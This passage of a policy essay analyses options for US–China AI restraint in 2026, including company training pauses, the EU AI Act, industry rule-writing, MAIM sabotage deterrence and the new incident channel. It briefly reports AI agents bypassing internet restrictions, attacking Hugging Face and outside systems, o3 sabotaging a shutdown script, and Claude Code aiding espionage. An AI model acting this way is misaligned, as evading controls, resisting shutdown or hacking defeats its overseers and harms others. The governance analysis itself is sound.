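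In the same month, Anthropic did sacrifice revenue for its principles, losing its Pentagon business rather than dropping its limits on military use. A long pause in development would be riskier, because a company could lose its place in the whole market rather than one customer's revenue.

Later in the year, companies did stop some work. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the Hugging Face attack it paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After some of its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic suspended some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

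In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

These pauses show that a company can stop quickly without a treaty or court order, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop for long. Suppose the firm in the example earns its profit of 3 evenly over a year. A two-week pause costs it about 0.12. Since the firm could lose 5 in a catastrophe, it benefits from the pause if the risk falls by more than 2.3 percentage points. An indefinite pause costs the whole 3, which is more than the firm could save even by eliminating the risk.

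The companies also acted after their own systems had caused trouble, when continuing might have brought lawsuits and further attacks. They decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart, and nobody required their competitors to do the same.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had already proposed a way to spread the cost. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would all resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The scheme could start as a voluntary agreement, which would raise antitrust problems, or a government could require it by law. A similar arrangement between states would work only if each government believed the other's test results.

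### Binding law in Europe

The European Union can regulate AI companies without relying on their promises. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. Companies may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, but the law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must test the model, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

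Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, examine a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to change the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, though losing its European customers might cost it more.

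| | Évian proposals | Amodei's evaluators | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | None committed themselves | Anthropic and OpenAI | Six American companies | Every provider in the European market |
| Who decides what outsiders see | Not settled | Mainly the companies | Each company and its auditor | The Commission, within the law |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation | Fines or removal from the market |

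Companies helped to shape the detailed European rules but did not have the final say. Independent experts consulted developers, researchers and civil society, then drafted a code of practice that explains how a provider can comply with the Act. Most leading American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

In principle, the European Commission could examine American and Chinese models under the same rules, although neither Washington nor Beijing would readily let the other examine its country's models. That experience would be useful for an agreement between the two governments. But a company can avoid the Commission by keeping a model off the European market, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems made solely for military or national security purposes. It also largely exempts research before a model reaches the market.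 A dangerous model could therefore remain in a laboratory or with an army, where the Commission could not examine it.

American law is more scattered. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that several states require developers to disclose safety plans and serious incidents, and that Illinois requires safety audits. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A lawsuit can punish a company and deter others, but it comes too late to prevent the harm that prompted it.

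### Who should write the rules

Supporters of a formal role for companies argue that governments lack some of the technical knowledge needed to write good rules. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, describes the problem as a separation between governments, which have the authority to make rules, and companies, which have the ability to build the technology. A limit written without the companies might restrict the wrong thing or be easy to evade. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked for safety rules that come from democratic institutions but are "informed by technical expertise".

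AI companies have also drafted proposals for legislation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would require frontier developers to publish regular reports on their risks and hire independent evaluators. Amodei followed this with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei means these principles as a minimum and opposes using federal law to broadly override state laws.

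Mowshowitz worries about Anthropic's wider strategy. The company develops frontier AI partly to set an example of responsible practice, but its competitors may copy its speed too. This matters for co-authorship because a developer can write sensible rules for the AI race without questioning whether anyone should be racing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, makes a similar case in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*. She wants governments to build their own expertise and use their purchasing power, since public procurement accounts for about 13 percent of GDP in rich countries.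 Governments could refuse to buy systems that had not passed safety tests.

Technical knowledge does not guarantee a workable draft, either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and finds that the duties it lists have to be phased in sequence, with prerequisites the blueprint does not state. The outside audits and comparable safety reports it calls for cannot begin on the day the law takes effect.

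The critics' strongest argument concerns enforcement. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, consulted more than 200 experts and concluded that companies cannot manage these risks through self-regulation. Some companies take more care than others, and the careful ones have no assurance that their competitors will be careful too. The researchers want governments to set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally. In 2026, developers repeatedly said that they could not slow down alone, which supports this conclusion.

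Companies can still help draft binding rules. The NYU brief criticises governments for consulting the "private sector" with too little transparency and for treating it as a single group. Anthropic, for example, wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia earns its money by selling chips. An official who hears from both can use one company's evidence to test the other's. The brief doesn't propose an institution, but its publisher plans a second paper with specific options.

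Brookings offers a more definite plan. It recommends that the G7 accept the executives' offer of a standards body on two conditions: governments and civil society must take part, and the standards must be enforceable. (Google and Meta are among the institution's donors.)

The models for this role come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them can be blacklisted, which makes banks reluctant to deal with it. The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. In both cases, officials drew on the banks' knowledge but kept the power to punish them.

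Brookings mainly wants standards for how AI companies treat competitors and customers, such as fair access to computing power. An agreement on restraint would also have to cover training runs and loss of control. It would need China too, which the executives reportedly wanted to exclude. China joined the Financial Action Task Force in 2007 and the Basel Committee in 2009, years after other countries founded them. An AI standards body might grow in the same way, but Beijing would have little reason to join one whose members were using chip controls to keep China behind.

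## The case that no such agreement can work, and narrower alternatives

Benefit-sharing, joint projects and a formal role for companies are all meant to make restraint attractive enough for rivals to accept. Some critics think no such inducement can work. If they are right, governments would have to settle for smaller agreements. The United States and China began discussing one in September 2026.

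### A technology with too many uses

Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman have both held up the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison misleads governments, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and matters far less in world politics than the bomb. By contrast, most uses of AI will probably be commercial, or military uses other than weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions.

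The article describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, so the countries that control these materials can decide who else gets them. AI has no equivalent material. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers already take them to China, Chinese companies have a strong commercial reason to learn to make them, and better algorithms get more out of weaker chips. A trained model is also software that anyone can copy, and companies often make money by spreading it widely.

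The value of AI also rises gradually. Even one old nuclear weapon changes how every other country treats its owner, whereas an old AI model is just less useful than a new one. The article therefore proposes relying on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

These points count less against common security than against non-proliferation. Palme wanted mutual restraint between two countries that already had nuclear weapons, and neither needed to control the other's uranium. The article also accepts that superintelligence might resemble the bomb by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, though it calls this idea ambiguous and unproven. The MIRI researchers' proposed halt is meant to address that possibility.

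The objection that AI's value rises gradually is harder to answer. If every improvement brings a little more profit and military power, negotiators have no obvious place to set a limit, and each side will want it just above its own best model. Standards bodies don't solve this problem. Airlines accept safety standards partly because nobody is asking the industry to stop building better aircraft.

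Chips still give governments some control over AI. The United States tightened its export controls in November 2026, and *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that the new rules have slowed some Chinese models. But Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

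### A rival that would cheat or catch up

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, see AI as a contest over industrial inputs, namely chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. Their paper, for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting weapons and capping them, which makes no sense for AI. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (A note at the end says that Claude largely wrote this part of the paper, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of the authors.)

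Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would shield Chinese companies from it. China could then catch up while the treaty held the United States back. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and expertise, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

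Their objection to verification is hard to reconcile with this policy. They say that nobody can inspect or cap the use of chips, but an export ban that covers cloud computing also requires the government to know where the chips are and who is using them. If the government can get that information, inspectors could use much of it to check a limit; otherwise, the ban will leak too. Dodge and Hochberg admit that today's controls leak, citing a review of public tenders that found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to reach restricted chips through the cloud.

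Their German example shows a failure of enforcement. By their own account, other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Better inspections would not have helped. A treaty on AI would also need governments willing to act on what inspectors found.

They are right that an equal limit helps whichever country is behind. Palme wanted parity and would have accepted that result, so the dispute is about whether an American lead would make Americans safe.

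A lead over China would not protect Americans from losing control of an American system. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. The scenario was contrived and o3 is now an old model, but Dodge and Hochberg take the result seriously enough to suggest that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". They still recommend going faster, and don't propose that a country use its lead to slow down and make its systems safer, as Amodei hopes.

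A more recent AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, offers a simpler answer to the fear of cheating. It argues that the two countries could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies, and would not need to wait for futuristic technology to verify a deal. The obstacle would then be political, since each government would have to let the auditors in.

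### Deadlock until a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that either government will do this soon. Their paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), argues that Washington has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that it currently prefers not to regulate them at all. Beijing, they argue, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

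Companies make the deadlock worse, because they increasingly control the computing power, the best models and the direction of research. Other governments could press for rules, but many are relying on AI for growth or need access to American and Chinese technology. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits and clearer principles will not overcome these interests. Governments may not agree to binding rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, such as a financial collapse, a misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control.

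Wilkinson and colleagues give several precedents, including the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter capital requirements for banks. In each case experts had understood the danger for years, but governments acted only after the damage was done. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have not reliably produced good rules; the response to COVID-19, for example, was disjointed. They want governments to draft treaties before a crisis, agree on unacceptable risks and give their AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency.

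This objection is more to the timing of an agreement than to the idea. A government that expects a crisis has good reason to prepare the inspections and legal powers now. Waiting is also a gamble that the world will be able to recover and learn from the first crisis, as it did from Chernobyl. If the first serious loss of control is too large to recover from, there will be no later negotiations. A crisis might also push the rivals further apart, for example if each blamed the other for a cyberattack that an AI system had started by itself.

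The events of 2026 partly support Wilkinson and colleagues. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, companies paused some training and the two governments agreed to warn each other about incidents, but neither agreed to limit development. So a fairly small incident can lead to a modest agreement, but a binding agreement may need a bigger shock.

The first agreement to result from Chernobyl was narrow. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them but does not limit weapons.

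### Sabotage in place of a treaty

States might also restrain each other through threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's AI project if it is an aggressive bid for dominance. They might start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the computers or power supply of the data centre, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

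Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this already describes the position of the AI powers. A rival's success could leave a state defenceless, and a rival's loss of control could be just as bad, so the state has reason to stop the rival's project. Data centres are large and much easier to damage than to protect. They see no need for a treaty, but they suggest ways to make the threats more stable, including building data centres far from cities, making clear which actions would bring which response, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

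MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation, but MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, based on what it believes a laboratory is about to achieve.

The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a state from racing. In the game from earlier sections, a state gets 10 by racing alone when g = 15. If successful sabotage only stops the project and returns the state to 0, the state loses nothing by trying, however likely the sabotage is. It holds back only if failure would leave it worse off than that. If it would lose 10 in wrecked equipment and wasted investment, for example, sabotage would have to succeed more than half the time to deter it. The state could also try again, since computer code and trained staff would survive most attacks.

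A rival would still have a strong motive to attack, since it expects a payoff of −30 if it holds back while the other side races. It would accept an expected loss of up to 15 for a 50 percent chance of preventing that. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to create stability from the same danger of war that frightened the Palme Commission.

Threats also need a clear trigger. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a bid for superintelligence may look like an ordinary training run until it is nearly finished. The rivals would have to agree on what counts as an aggressive project and let each other verify that nobody had started one. That would be much of the agreement MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary. MAIM may therefore be more useful as the penalty for breaking a treaty than as a replacement for one.

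### Which objections would apply to any arms control

Suppose that governments owned every frontier laboratory and that AI earned no money. Some of these objections would disappear.

If advanced AI involved no private developers or large economic gains, the argument in the AI Frontiers article would be much weaker, because it rests on commercial uses and on companies' reasons to spread their models. It would still be hard to control software that anyone can copy. Wilkinson and colleagues' points about company power and governments' hopes for growth would no longer apply, but the US–China rivalry and China's refusal to expose its models to inspectors would remain.

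Dodge and Hochberg would fear cheating almost as much if states owned the AI developers. Critics of arms control had the same fear about the Soviet Union, whose laboratories and missile factories all belonged to the state. Private ownership strengthens Dodge and Hochberg's case somewhat, since they also argue that proprietary models make verification impossible. Economic gain strengthens it more, because their claim that AI is a contest over industrial inputs would be much weaker if nobody wanted the chips for business.

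MAIM would work in much the same way with state laboratories as with private ones, and might be safer. An attack on a commercial data centre could cut off hospitals and banks in many countries. Companies also build such centres for ordinary business, so a rival would find it harder to tell which ones they use for advanced AI.

Payments, contracts and domestic law can help address the objections that depend on private ownership and profit, but distrust of a rival calls for verification and enforcement, as it did in 1982.

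### Agreeing where neither side profits from the danger

Governments could cooperate only against dangers that benefit none of them, without limiting AI development itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want something like this alongside deterrence. They argue that the United States and China share an interest in keeping terrorists from getting AI that could help make weapons, just as the superpowers shared an interest in keeping them from getting nuclear material.

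Such agreements need much less trust. Suppose that one government learns of an AI-assisted attack by a criminal group and can warn its rival. The warning costs it 1, because it reveals something about its own intelligence. The attack would cost the rival 10, with a one-in-five chance of spreading back and doing the same damage at home. The government saves an expected 2 by sending the warning, so it does better to send it even if the rival never returns the favour. (These numbers are also invented.)

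But fighting misuse can mean giving up commercial or military advantages. A terrorist can most easily use a powerful model if its weights are public, and publishing weights is central to the business of several Chinese developers. A serious agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals would restrict some of these releases, so China would give up part of its economic gain.

It is also not always clear who counts as a non-state group. Dodge and Hochberg cite a November 2025 report in which Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. The tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. A government that uses AI to spy will be reluctant to help its rival stop every kind of AI-assisted hacking. Even so, both sides have begun to restrict dangerous tools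 for their own reasons. According to A News, Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking.

Warnings about accidents raise different problems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face might require a warning under Triolo's threshold if any of the computers were in China, but perhaps not under Chan's.

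Triolo adds that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, only some states have such rules so far. A company may also hesitate to report an incident if the details will go to Beijing. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the governments can protect sensitive information.

### Safety research that a rival could misuse

Both countries want AI systems that stay under control, so safety research seems like an obvious area for cooperation, though some of it also makes AI more powerful. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into successful products.

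*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) sorts research areas by how much cooperation could help a rival do harm. The paper considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities (everywhere or mainly in the rival country), reveal sensitive information, or let the rival do damage, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software.

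The risk of joint research depends on its type. If scientists from both countries jointly tested a model's ability to design a pathogen or break into a network, each side might learn how good the other's systems were and how to improve its own. A shared computing facility could give a hostile partner a way into the other side's systems. Bucknall and colleagues favour research on verification and on shared protocols, such as common procedures for testing a model safely. Two laboratories can follow the same procedure without showing each other their models or results.

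Rivals also have a particular reason to do verification research together. A method for proving that a data centre is not training a forbidden model is useful only if the other side believes the proof, so there is little point in developing it alone. If American and Chinese engineers designed it together, each side could check it for weaknesses. They would have to avoid testing it on their most secret facilities, and a state might still learn how to evade the method by helping to build it.

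The work would reduce one of the main obstacles to agreeing on a limit later, without committing either government to one now.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Before that month's summit in Washington, Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, as Arab 48 reports in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

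On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. It said the next exchange would be by November and the two countries would set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". A day later, China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November and the channel would be for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

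According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's statement does not use the term, and the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Its use therefore does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss a limit on systems far more capable than people.

The published terms are very short and don't specify which incidents require a warning, who will run the channel or how the other side should respond to a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the staffing and the response were still not public in mid-November.

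Bessent gave a fuller account of the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such exchanges would resemble the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend. Bessent also warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

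Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had gone further and agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that competition would not affect this understanding (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

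The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account of the meeting does not mention specific limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover much more, if both sides accept Bessent's version. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The word "involved" covers both a commander who approves each strike and one who approves an entire operation.

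It is unclear whether the formal exchange due by November took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but this was not a round of the dialogue. Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November, but this does not show that the officials met.

Meanwhile, technological competition between the US and China intensified. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres. In December, China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain". VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it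 can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### Whether small agreements lead to restraint

The Cold War gives some support to the hope that warnings can lead to limits. In 1971, as part of their talks on limiting strategic arms, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Eight months later they signed their first agreements limiting those arms. But they were already discussing limits when they made the accident agreement, and Washington and Beijing are not known to be negotiating any limit on AI development.

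An incident channel could still change what the two governments believe about the risk. At g = 15, the example is a prisoner's dilemma because both sides put the risk from one racer at 10 percent. If shared reports of accidents convinced both that this risk was above 20 percent, the game would become a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if the other did. The reports would also give officials in each country a reason to build up the staff and legal powers that a larger agreement would need.

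Successful safety cooperation could instead make a race more likely, though less dangerous. At g = 0, a state in the example holds back because racing alone would bring a military edge of 5 and an expected loss of 10. If joint research cut the risk from 10 percent to 4 percent, racing alone would bring a net gain of 1, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. This is no reason to avoid safety research, but it means that cooperation on safety cannot be counted as progress towards restraint.

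The dialogue is also tied to trade. Chinese officials describe it as part of the economic and trade consultations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Palme Commission advised against this kind of linkage. If the truce collapses, the two countries could lose the AI talks too, perhaps when they most need a way to warn each other.

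For now, the agreements cover information about accidents and, according to Bessent, the use of AI in military operations. Either country could comply fully and still train the most powerful model it can build. Joint work on verification would do more to make a limit on development possible, but neither government's September statement mentions it.
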